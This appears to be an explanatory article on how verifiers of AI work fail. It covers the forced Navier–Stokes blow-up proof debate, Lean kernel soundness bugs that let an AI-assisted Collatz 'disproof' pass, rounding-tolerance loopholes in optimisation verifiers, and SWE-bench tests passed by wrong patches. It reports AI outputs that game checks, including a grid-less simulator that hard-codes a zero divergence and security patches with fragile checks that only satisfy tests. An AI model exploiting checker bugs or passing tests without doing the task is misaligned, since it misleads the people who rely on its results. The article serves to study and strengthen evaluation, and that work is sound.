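On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and develops a vortex, which spirals inwards and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up. The speed becomes infinite while the total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then formalised it in Lean in 17 hours.

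### What the force does

Without restrictions on the force, the problem would be trivial, because you could push the fluid infinitely hard. C rules this out by requiring the force to be smooth at all times, including the moment of blow-up. A smooth force of this kind has a maximum strength, so in a finite time it can directly add only a finite amount of speed, and any unbounded growth has to come from the fluid's own motion.

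Two simple equations show the difference. If du/dt = f, where f is the force, u can become infinite in a finite time only if f does. But if du/dt = u² + f, u = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1 even when f = 0, because du/dt and u² grow together and cancel exactly. The term (u · ∇)u in the Navier–Stokes equations also multiplies the velocity by itself, in a sense, but pressure and friction make such a cancellation much harder.

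An easy way to produce a force f is to write down any flow that keeps the fluid's volume constant, substitute it into the main equation, and call whatever is left over f. The flow then solves the equation by definition. But if the flow blows up, terms in the equation become infinite, and in general so does the remainder. OpenAI's proof defines the force this way, and its achievement is a flow whose infinite terms cancel so precisely that the remainder is smooth.

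Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this general strategy over several years, but the forces in their constructions were not smooth enough for the prize problem. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI models to extend the strategy to smooth forces for fluids without friction.

### Why the proof does not carry over to unforced fluids

Ten days after the announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that an obvious next step, reducing the force to zero, cannot work for any construction that shares two particular features with OpenAI's.

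The first feature is a set of limits on the flow averaged around the vortex's axis. They restrict how fast this average and its derivatives grow near the point of blow-up, but allow faster variation across the vortex than along it. The second feature is that the flow is perfectly symmetric about the axis in a small, shrinking ball around that point.

Their argument depends on the difference between smooth functions and analytic ones. A smooth function can be zero in one region and nonzero in another, but an analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere else. A zero force is analytic, and so is constant gravity. If the force is analytic in space, then by a classical theorem the flow is too, at each moment before the blow-up. The symmetry in the small ball must then extend to the whole region around it. Constantin and colleagues then prove that a flow with this symmetry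 throughout cannot blow up if it stays within the given growth limits. OpenAI's proof avoids the contradiction because its force is smooth but not analytic.

Howlett (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the theorem shows OpenAI's method can never be extended to solve the full problem. This is right if "method" means a construction with both features. But the theorem does not rule out blow-up in an unforced fluid, which a construction without the symmetric core, for example, might still achieve.

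*A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) shows that if the fluid is already moving at the start, even a uniformly small force is enough to cause blow-up. This makes it harder to think of the blow-up as something the force does to a passive fluid. But Constantin and colleagues have proved that the force can't be exactly zero in constructions of this type.

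### Did OpenAI solve the right problem?

Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepts that OpenAI has settled the Clay problem, but he told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". The theorem by Constantin and colleagues convinced him that the forced version was different from the problem mathematicians really wanted to solve. Most groups had been working without a force, as Martínez-Zoroa confirmed, because they wanted to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion. They learn less about that from a force designed to fit one flow. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a more readable account of part of the proof, Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work "a major advance on" the prize problem, which is a little short of calling it a solution.

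Córdoba defended the forced version, arguing that it makes complete sense to include an external force because all the fluids we know of are under one. His argument is a good reason to study forced flows in general, but it is weaker support for the very special force in OpenAI's proof.

OpenAI's staff gave options A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been working on forced blow-up for years. Howlett's description of the AI system as finding and exploiting a loophole in the framing of the question is therefore misleading about who chose the route. Using an option the setter openly offered is also quite different from answering Erdős 728 with a = b = n.

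Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Fefferman as "thrilled that the problem was solved" and reports that he called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. His reaction is strong evidence that OpenAI's proof is not a false accept. But he spoke before Constantin and colleagues published their theorem, so he did not yet know that the force was essential to this kind of construction.

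In the same article, Fefferman explained why the prize problem has no walls around the fluid. With a wall, the fluid's interaction with it may cause a blow-up, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". Silvestre's side could make the same argument against an external force. The reply is that a smooth force can't supply the infinite speed directly, but a wall can't either.

### What the Clay Institute has decided

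The institute published its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) three days after OpenAI's. *ミレニアム懸賞問題*, from the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞 (2026), reports that by 21 November the institute had described the problem as apparently settled and listed it as "Active", separately from the "Unsolved" problems. The institute had not awarded a prize.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires a solution to be published in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal, and then to undergo at least two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. The prize therefore could not be awarded before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, and the institute doesn't accept direct submissions. The institute may also include in an award people whose earlier work provided insights crucial to the solution, which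 could apply to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

The rules require a solution to answer the questions in the official description, even if mathematicians may have hoped for a different answer, and a paper on a closely related question does not qualify. For five of the seven problems, if a counterexample shows only that the problem needs rewording or that a special case should be removed, the institute may pay a small prize and leave the million dollars on offer. This exception does not apply to Navier–Stokes, for which the institute will evaluate a resolution "in either direction" by the standard procedure. The institute has sole discretion over whether an answer is satisfactory, so it could still refuse one, but little in the rules would support a refusal.

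Under this wording, a proof of A, that unforced fluids always stay smooth, would also solve the official problem, because A is one of the four statements. The problem would then have two correct solutions that appear to contradict each other.

### Whose intention counts?

If the setter is alive, the obvious method is to ask, but this has limits. Fefferman wrote the description, but under the rules the institute he wrote it for decides what satisfies it. A setter may also not have thought about the distinction that later matters. In 2000 nobody could tell whether allowing a force would retain the heart of the problem, because that depends on mathematics that is still unknown. C will have pointed solvers toward the right answer if someone finds an unforced blow-up, and away from it if A is true.

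When the setter is dead, other people have to reconstruct the intention. A fuller version of the question by the same author, as exists for problem 124, is strong evidence. So is an answer such as a = b = n, which Erdős would surely have excluded if anyone had pointed it out. A short solution is only weak evidence that the setter meant something else, because many real problems have short solutions that people missed. Bloom and the experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted know the subject well enough to make these judgements, but their revised statements are still interpretations of what Erdős wanted.

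A whole field can't be a setter in the same sense. Silvestre's "we" refers to researchers who never had to agree on one wording, and Córdoba, who belongs to the same field, sees more value in the forced problem. Their preferences matter for deciding what to work on next, but they can't make an answer to option C incorrect. The institute's own short description of the problem, *Navier-Stokes Equation*, adds another aim by saying that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". A Lean check provides the certitude, and since September Lei and Ren have been rewriting the proof so that other mathematicians can understand it.

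## How do bugs in the checking program let wrong answers through?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that the halving and 3n + 1 steps mentioned earlier always lead to 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but only because of a bug in the kernel. The proof was invalid, and comparing the Lean statement with the original problem could not have revealed the bug.

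### The missing check in Lean's kernel

Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, gives the developers' account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "natural number", "list of numbers" or "proof of this statement". The kernel verifies a proof by checking that the types fit together at every step. If it skips an expression, it can accept something of the wrong type as a proof.

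Lean's kernel has special rules for types that users define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a user can define a tree as a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because it uses trees inside another type, the list. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type. If the containing type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the kernel left that parameter out of the auxiliary type and never checked the argument supplied for it. Using a suitably chosen argument of the wrong type, a user could then get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no valid proof.

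In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a false one, so anyone with a proof of `False` can prove any theorem in one more step. Kumar could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture the same way.

Kumar had used AI to produce the disproof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.

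Someone writing an ordinary proof would not have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, does check the argument in question. The exploit needed a program that bypassed the front end and sent the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions however they reach it. This matters more for AI systems than for most human users, because a system that can run code and gets credit only for accepted proofs has both the means and an incentive to find unusual ways to reach the kernel.

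According to the release note from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug even against Comparator, which benchmarks use to guard against dishonest submissions. An earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, was less serious. It also allowed a proof of `False`, but only if the hostile program ran in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator users were safe, according to Lean's release note of 22 July. By 10 August the developers had fixed five soundness bugs, including these two. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 say that two of the five affected Comparator unless people also ran an external checker.

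### Why an independent checker accepted the proof too

Kumar's file also passed Nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and had a different bug in how it handled expressions that extract one component from a larger structure. Kumar's file contained an expression that this version wrongly accepted, in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the Nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it.

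Lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro is writing in Lean together with a proof that it works correctly, did share the kernel's bug. Its code for handling these definitions is a port of the official code and had the same omission. The correctness proof did not yet cover that code. De Moura writes that Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to complete the proof.

Agreement between lean4lean and the official kernel was therefore no evidence on this point. Nanoda's agreement should have been better evidence, since Bailey had written it independently, but independent checkers protect against accidental errors better than against deliberate attacks. Suppose two checkers each pass one flawed proof in a thousand. If the flaws are accidental and the checkers fail independently, both will pass only about one flawed proof in a million. But someone looking for bugs needs to find only one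 in each checker and can then exploit both in the same proof.

Kumar believes the two bugs came to light at about the same time by coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the timing was because models had recently become good enough to find the bugs.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported some. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI system to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was looking for bugs, so nobody had submitted these as real mathematics,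 but the cases show that a second checker can catch mistakes in the first.

Paulson has a stronger argument about the size of the kernel. Isabelle's developers construct recursive data types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't make the logic contradictory. Lean's kernel has these types built in, so it contains more code that must be right. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4 to people who care most about soundness. But a benchmark that switched from Lean would lose direct use of Lean's large mathematical library and the thousands of open problems that people have already stated in Lean.

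### Proving that the checker is right

Lean's developers chose to add more checkers and to prove some of them correct. Version 4.35.0 comes with four extra checkers and a command that reruns a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency. Everything it accepts is true in a model built from set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude models wrote the program and the consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision.

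The guarantee covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler and runtime it depends on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would affect both programs only if it occurred in both languages' compilers. However, the programs share a consistency proof that was checked by Lean's official kernel, so a mistake in that check could affect both.

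Bugs outside the kernel can let wrong proofs through. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of that theorem as checked. The security firm had used GPT-5.6 to find the bug, which was in a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings, not in the kernel's logic.

Another bug came from a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons and looked them up by hash, a short number computed from each expression. Different expressions occasionally have the same hash. According to *Test "rec-missing-ih"* from Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares checkers on a common set of tests, such a collision could make a comparison succeed when it would otherwise have failed. The developers replaced the shortcut, and the Arena now includes this case.

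Lean's developers argued in June 2026 slides for having many kernels, because disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Agreement is much stronger evidence that a proof is correct when the programs were written separately. The checker described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* rejects all 49 bad proofs in the tests and accepts 100 of the 102 good ones. But its developers started from Nanoda's code, so its agreement with Nanoda is much weaker evidence.

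Many AI-generated proofs have not yet been rechecked in this way. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, argues that such code provides important evidence but that AI-generated code needs some tests first. As of November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's collection. But the three retractions the post mentions all involved a sign error in papers without Lean code. Ordinary mistakes in unchecked proofs are probably still a bigger danger than bugs in Lean.

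### Rechecking the proofs in OEIS Open

Epoch AI found a different kind of discrepancy when it ran one model's proofs through a second program. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested AI models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. An AI system had translated the conjectures into Lean, and a model could resolve each one by proving or disproving it. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, with a budget of up to $50 per conjecture.

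SafeVerify, an older tool with the same purpose as Comparator, accepted these proofs. Adamczewski then ran all of Opus 4.8's submissions through Comparator. Comparator rejected proofs that SafeVerify had accepted for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of computing resources. This changed the score from 147 to 147 − 5 + 2 = 144.

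The score barely changed, from 29.9 to 29.3 per cent, because the errors partly cancelled out. The two programs disagreed about seven conjectures. Comparator refused five of the 147 accepted solutions, or 3.4 per cent, and accepted two proofs that the other program had wrongly rejected. Someone who wanted to cite one of the 147 results would care more about the five refusals than about the change in score. Adamczewski would have missed the two wrongly rejected proofs if the recheck had covered only accepted ones.

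The cross-check covered only Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scored 26 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 per cent under SafeVerify, and the same defective statements may have raised their scores. Even if they did, the ranking would stay the same, because five conjectures are only about one per cent of the benchmark.

SafeVerify and Comparator both use Lean's kernel to check the steps of a proof. Comparing their verdicts can reveal a defective statement or a resource limit that is too low, but a kernel bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof could make both accept an invalid proof. Guarding against such a bug also requires a checker with a different kernel.

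### When a rounding error becomes a record

Verifiers for optimisation problems often rely on rounded numbers. The usual format, double precision, keeps about 16 significant digits. Suppose points must lie at least 1 apart, and a solver puts two of them at (s, s, 0) and (s, 0, s), where s = 1/√2. The distance between them is exactly 1. But a computer that calculates s and then the distance in double precision gets 0.9999999999999999, so a strict test would reject a valid answer. To avoid this, programmers usually allow a small tolerance, which can let wrong answers through.

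Suppose the task is to place eleven points on a line, with neighbours at least 1 apart, in the shortest possible row. There are ten gaps, so the shortest valid row has length 10. The verifier tolerates an error of 10⁻⁶, so it accepts any gap of 0.999999 or more. A solver who makes every gap 0.99999999 gets a row of length 9.9999999, which the verifier accepts even though it is invalid. This row beats the record of 10 by 10⁻⁷, and a solver who used the whole tolerance could beat it by 10⁻⁵.

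In this example the verifier could remove the advantage by stretching the row until its smallest gap is exactly 1 before measuring it, which would make the length 10 again. Another safeguard is to require new records to beat old ones by some minimum amount, but that amount is hard to choose. A minimum of 10⁻⁸ would not stop the false record, and 10⁻⁴ would exclude many genuine improvements.

Very small improvements are common on EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents work on open mathematical problems and can see one another's best solutions. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports records on 11 problems between March and May 2026. On a problem about packing 21 circles into a rectangle, the best score rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255, a gain of about 10⁻⁷. If a verifier allowed errors of 10⁻⁶, a gain of that size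 could come entirely from circles that overlap slightly. A gain that passes a strict enough check is a real improvement. The platform sets a minimum improvement for each problem, partly so that rounding differences between computers don't change who is in first place.

The clearest example of a precision problem on EinsteinArena involves the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in eleven, where the record was 593 until agents on the platform found an arrangement of 594 balls. Agents later reached 604.

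A yes-or-no verdict on an arrangement of balls would not show agents whether they were getting closer to a valid one, so the verifier adds up all the overlaps between balls. An arrangement is valid only if the total is exactly zero. While working on 594 balls, agents reduced the total from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁵⁰. Double precision rounds 2 − 10⁻⁵⁰ to 2, so a verifier that used it could report no overlap for balls that do overlap. Bianchi and colleagues had to revise the verifier after launch, and eventually had it calculate with 80 digits.

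### Exact arithmetic and intervals

A verifier that computes with 80 digits can detect an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰, but it could still miss one of 10⁻⁹⁰. Exact arithmetic removes the problem. One of the agents noticed that many of the quantities that determine the distances between the 594 balls were very close to whole numbers. It adjusted the arrangement to make them exactly whole, so the verifier could check the result with whole-number arithmetic and no tolerance.

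The two points from the rounding example show why this works. If we multiply their coordinates by √2, they become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the required distance becomes √2. Comparing squared distances avoids the square root. The squared distance between the points is 0² + 1² + 1² = 2, exactly the required value, and the computer has nothing to round. The false record for eleven points also fails an exact test, because 99,999,999/100,000,000 is less than 1.

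Some answers contain numbers that a verifier cannot easily handle exactly, such as values of sines and logarithms. For these, the verifier can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. A distance between 1.0000002 and 1.0000005 is certainly at least 1, but if the bounds are 0.9999998 and 1.0000003, the distance could be less than 1, and the verifier has to repeat the calculation with more digits.

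More digits don't help when the true distance is exactly 1, because the lower bound may stay just below 1 however narrow the interval becomes. This happens often because many objects touch in a good packing. The solver then has to provide exact coordinates or, if the problem allows it, leave a little extra room. In the row of eleven points, gaps of 1.00000001 would add only 10⁻⁷ to the length and would pass an interval check easily.

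Intervals can also replace checks at random points. For a problem related to the prime number theorem, EinsteinArena's verifier checks ten million random points. If a solution broke a rule on one billionth of the range, the verifier would miss the violation about 99 per cent of the time. With interval arithmetic, a verifier can divide the range into small pieces and bound the function over each piece, which covers every point. This takes more computing, and the pieces may have to be very small where the function comes close to the allowed limit.

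Neither method helps if the program mishandles invalid input. The kissing-number verifier first divides each point's coordinates by its distance from the centre. For a point at the centre, this divides zero by zero, which in standard computer arithmetic gives NaN ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN is less than or greater than a number is false. A program that rejects an arrangement when some distance is less than 1 would therefore let NaN through, but one that accepts only when every distance is at least 1 would stop it. The two rules give the same result for ordinary numbers, so a programmer who tests only sensible arrangements would not notice the difference. Bianchi and colleagues took verifiers from earlier work and added checks for invalid submissions, and had to keep strengthening them against numerical instability and numbers too large for the computer to store.

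## How can a program pass its tests without doing the job?

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Even a check at ten million random points can miss a violation, and the tests that grade AI-written software usually try far fewer inputs. Suppose you ask for a function that recognises leap years and test it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that returns True for every multiple of four passes all three tests, but it also returns True for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years.

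Adding 1900 to the test suite would expose that mistake, but a suite covers only some of the properties people want from a program. Testing more years won't show whether another programmer could understand the code. Tests can also require something nobody asked for. If the suite calls a function named `is_leap` and the request never mentioned that name, a correct function named `leap_year` fails.

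### A fluid simulator with no grid

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to revive old scientific software and to write engineering programs from public specifications. Hidden verifiers graded the results. One of the thirteen engineering tasks was to write a fluid simulator.

Such a program normally divides space into a grid and calculates how the velocity in each cell changes over many small steps of time. To test it, you can use a flow with a known formula. One such flow is the Taylor–Green vortex, a pattern of swirls that friction gradually slows down. In two dimensions, its velocity has the components

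u = cos x · sin y · e^(−2νt) and v = −sin x · cos y · e^(−2νt),

where ν is again the viscosity. The verifier also graded the divergence, which measures how much fluid appears or disappears at each point. It should be zero, and a badly written simulator can get it wrong.

The specification included the formulas that the verifier used. One 134-line program had no grid. It evaluated those formulas and reported a divergence of zero, which was written directly into its code. Liu and colleagues copied this program and corrected the name of one output without changing the calculations, and the copy passed every check when they ran the verifier again.

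The verifier had accepted the divergence that the program reported without recalculating it. Liu and colleagues had avoided this mistake in another task, in which a program arranges the parts of a circuit and connects them with short wires. That task's verifier recalculates the total wire length from the submitted layout and compares it with the reported figure. For example, if a wire runs from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4), the verifier calculates its length as 7, regardless of what the program reports.

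Recalculating the divergence would have prevented a program from inventing the number, but it might not have stopped this shortcut. In the formulas above, ∂u/∂x = −sin x · sin y · e^(−2νt), and ∂v/∂y is the same expression with the opposite sign, so their sum, the divergence, is zero everywhere. A program that filled in a table of velocities from the formulas would therefore pass that check without simulating the flow. To make sure that solvers write a simulator, the setter also has to include flows for which the specification gives no formula.

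The three strongest models had written real simulators of 477 to 1,560 lines. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues treated the scores as evidence that the models could write simulators, but they withdrew that claim because the task never required one. They also caution that the 134-line program shows a limit of the verifier and does not establish what any agent intended. Using a formula the specification supplies is not obviously cheating.

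### Twenty-eight faults in the verifiers

While building and auditing the benchmark, Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their verifiers. Twenty-four caused the verifiers to reject correct solutions, and two caused them to accept incorrect ones. The paper does not explain what the remaining two did. In all but one case, Liu and colleagues first blamed the AI model.

The fluid task was one of the two false accepts. The other happened because a program had to pass only 90 per cent of its cases. A task on designing logic circuits had 13 cases, so a program could get full marks by passing 12, even if the verifier had proved that the thirteenth circuit gave a wrong output. A margin for error makes sense for rounded measurements like those in the previous section, but a circuit is wrong if it has even one proven counterexample.

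Many of the false rejects came from mistakes in the reference answers or gaps in the specification. In one task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which used a scale factor the specification never defined. In another, three models produced identical logs one step ahead of the reference, which contradicted the specification's own worked example. Four numerical limits were too tight for the specification's prescribed methods to meet.

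These counts don't show that false rejects are twelve times as common as false accepts. The people who run a benchmark have more reason to investigate when a strong model fails an engineering task than when it passes, because they expect it to pass. With famous mathematical problems, they expect failure, so a pass gives them more reason to investigate.

### How SWE-bench grades a repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, an AI system receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. The system then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

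The verifier applies the patch and runs tests that the system has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. Others already passed and should still pass, to catch patches that break something else. The new tests come from the pull request, the developer's original proposal to change the code. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that developers write such tests to check one particular change, not to distinguish every correct patch from every incorrect one.

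OpenAI hired software engineers to remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. In August 2024 it released the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to compare their models.

### Patches that pass but are wrong

One issue in SWE-bench Verified concerns SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy failed to create the point (1, 2) and gave an error about imaginary coordinates. CodeStory, an AI tool, wrote a patch that skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. SymPy then accepted (1, 2), but it also accepted (i, 1), which it should reject. This patch passed the benchmark's tests, as did the developers' patch, which repaired the check itself.

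Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used this example in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a study of the passing patches from three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to compare each AI patch with the developers' own, and these tests found differences for 29.6 per cent of the patches.

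A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, since an issue may allow several solutions. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6 per cent certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

Yu and colleagues found a higher rate of wrong patches among those that passed the tests when they studied the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' 11,041 passing patches, or 19.8 per cent. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. The same method exposed weak tests about as often in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with harder tasks,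 so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

The two studies covered different agents and also counted errors differently. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The original test used the password "secret". The new tests also tried passwords that were not text, such as whole numbers, and 25 patches failed because, unlike the developers' patch, they did not convert the password to text first. A number stored as a password would cause a real failure, but someone who reads the issue might not think of that case. The figure of 20 per cent therefore depends partly on how much of what the developers' patch does counts as part of the job. Wang, Pradel and Liu based their estimate of 11 per cent on patches that people judged certainly wrong.

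Newer models also write patches that pass tests but leave the problem in place. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious security vulnerabilities. The models rarely fixed a vulnerability completely without changing the software's other behaviour. They often blocked only some of the possible attacks, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose complex vulnerabilities, so the models would probably do better on ordinary bugs.

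### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct patch did not need. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned, so many valid patches failed before the tests even ran.
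- In 18.8 per cent, the tests covered behaviour that the task did not describe. One pull request fixed three separate issues in a SymPy function. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed to solve, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, the about 82 faulty tasks found in the audit would make up 16 per cent of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low. Faults on this scale matter little when the best system solves 20 per cent of the tasks. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, and faulty tests could account for many of the roughly 95 tasks still unsolved.

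A model can still pass an unfair test if it memorized the original patch during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not specify. The model's reasoning included the statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A patch written this way may be correct, but passing the test is weak evidence of how well the model repairs software it has not seen.

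OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review found faults in 200 of its 731 tasks, and software engineers found them in 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Most of the faults were again unfair tests or unclear descriptions. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that were too weak to reject incomplete patches. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the AI-assisted review.

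A model can pass some broken tasks. The best reported score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3 per cent, so the model failed just under 20 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of those. The audit doesn't show how many of those passes came from weak tests, memory or lucky guesses at unstated requirements.

Whether tests are unfair in this way depends largely on how the benchmark was built. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for tests that rely on a name or file path that the task never states and an agent cannot infer. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of linked programming tasks, 25 of the 98 graded stages had at least one such test. Parts of the code that depended on a hidden name or path failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, against 48.4 per cent for similar parts that did not. Removing the affected tests left the ranking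 of agents largely unchanged. Among four other benchmarks, a third or more of the tasks had this fault when the descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

When maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a patch into the project's code, they look for more than tests can check. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared maintainers' standards with those set by tests.

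In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches, and none was ready to merge. The table shows how often they found each type of problem.

| Problem | In 11 patches that failed the tests | In 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
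| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or wrong documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing patches got the main function wrong. The other three behaved as requested but needed more work. METR estimated that a person would take 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready. The percentages are very rough because only four patches passed. But it is not surprising that passing patches lacked documentation about as often as failing ones, since tests of a program's behaviour could hardly have detected that it was missing.

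METR (2026) then had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, without telling them which patches came from AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore counted 68 per cent as a perfect score, so a model scored 50 per cent if the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its patches.

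Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the tests. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has an even chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes using the tests and 8 minutes using the maintainers' judgement, although METR warns that such estimates are unstable on this benchmark.

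The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not resolve the issue correctly, broke other code, or had poor code quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

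A patch that leaves the bug in place or breaks other code is a false accept on any reasonable view of the task. A patch that works but has poor style is a false accept only if the intended achievement is code that a project would merge. If the setter only wants to know whether a model can fix the bug, a pass is the correct result. So METR's "roughly half" does not measure the share of passing patches that don't work.

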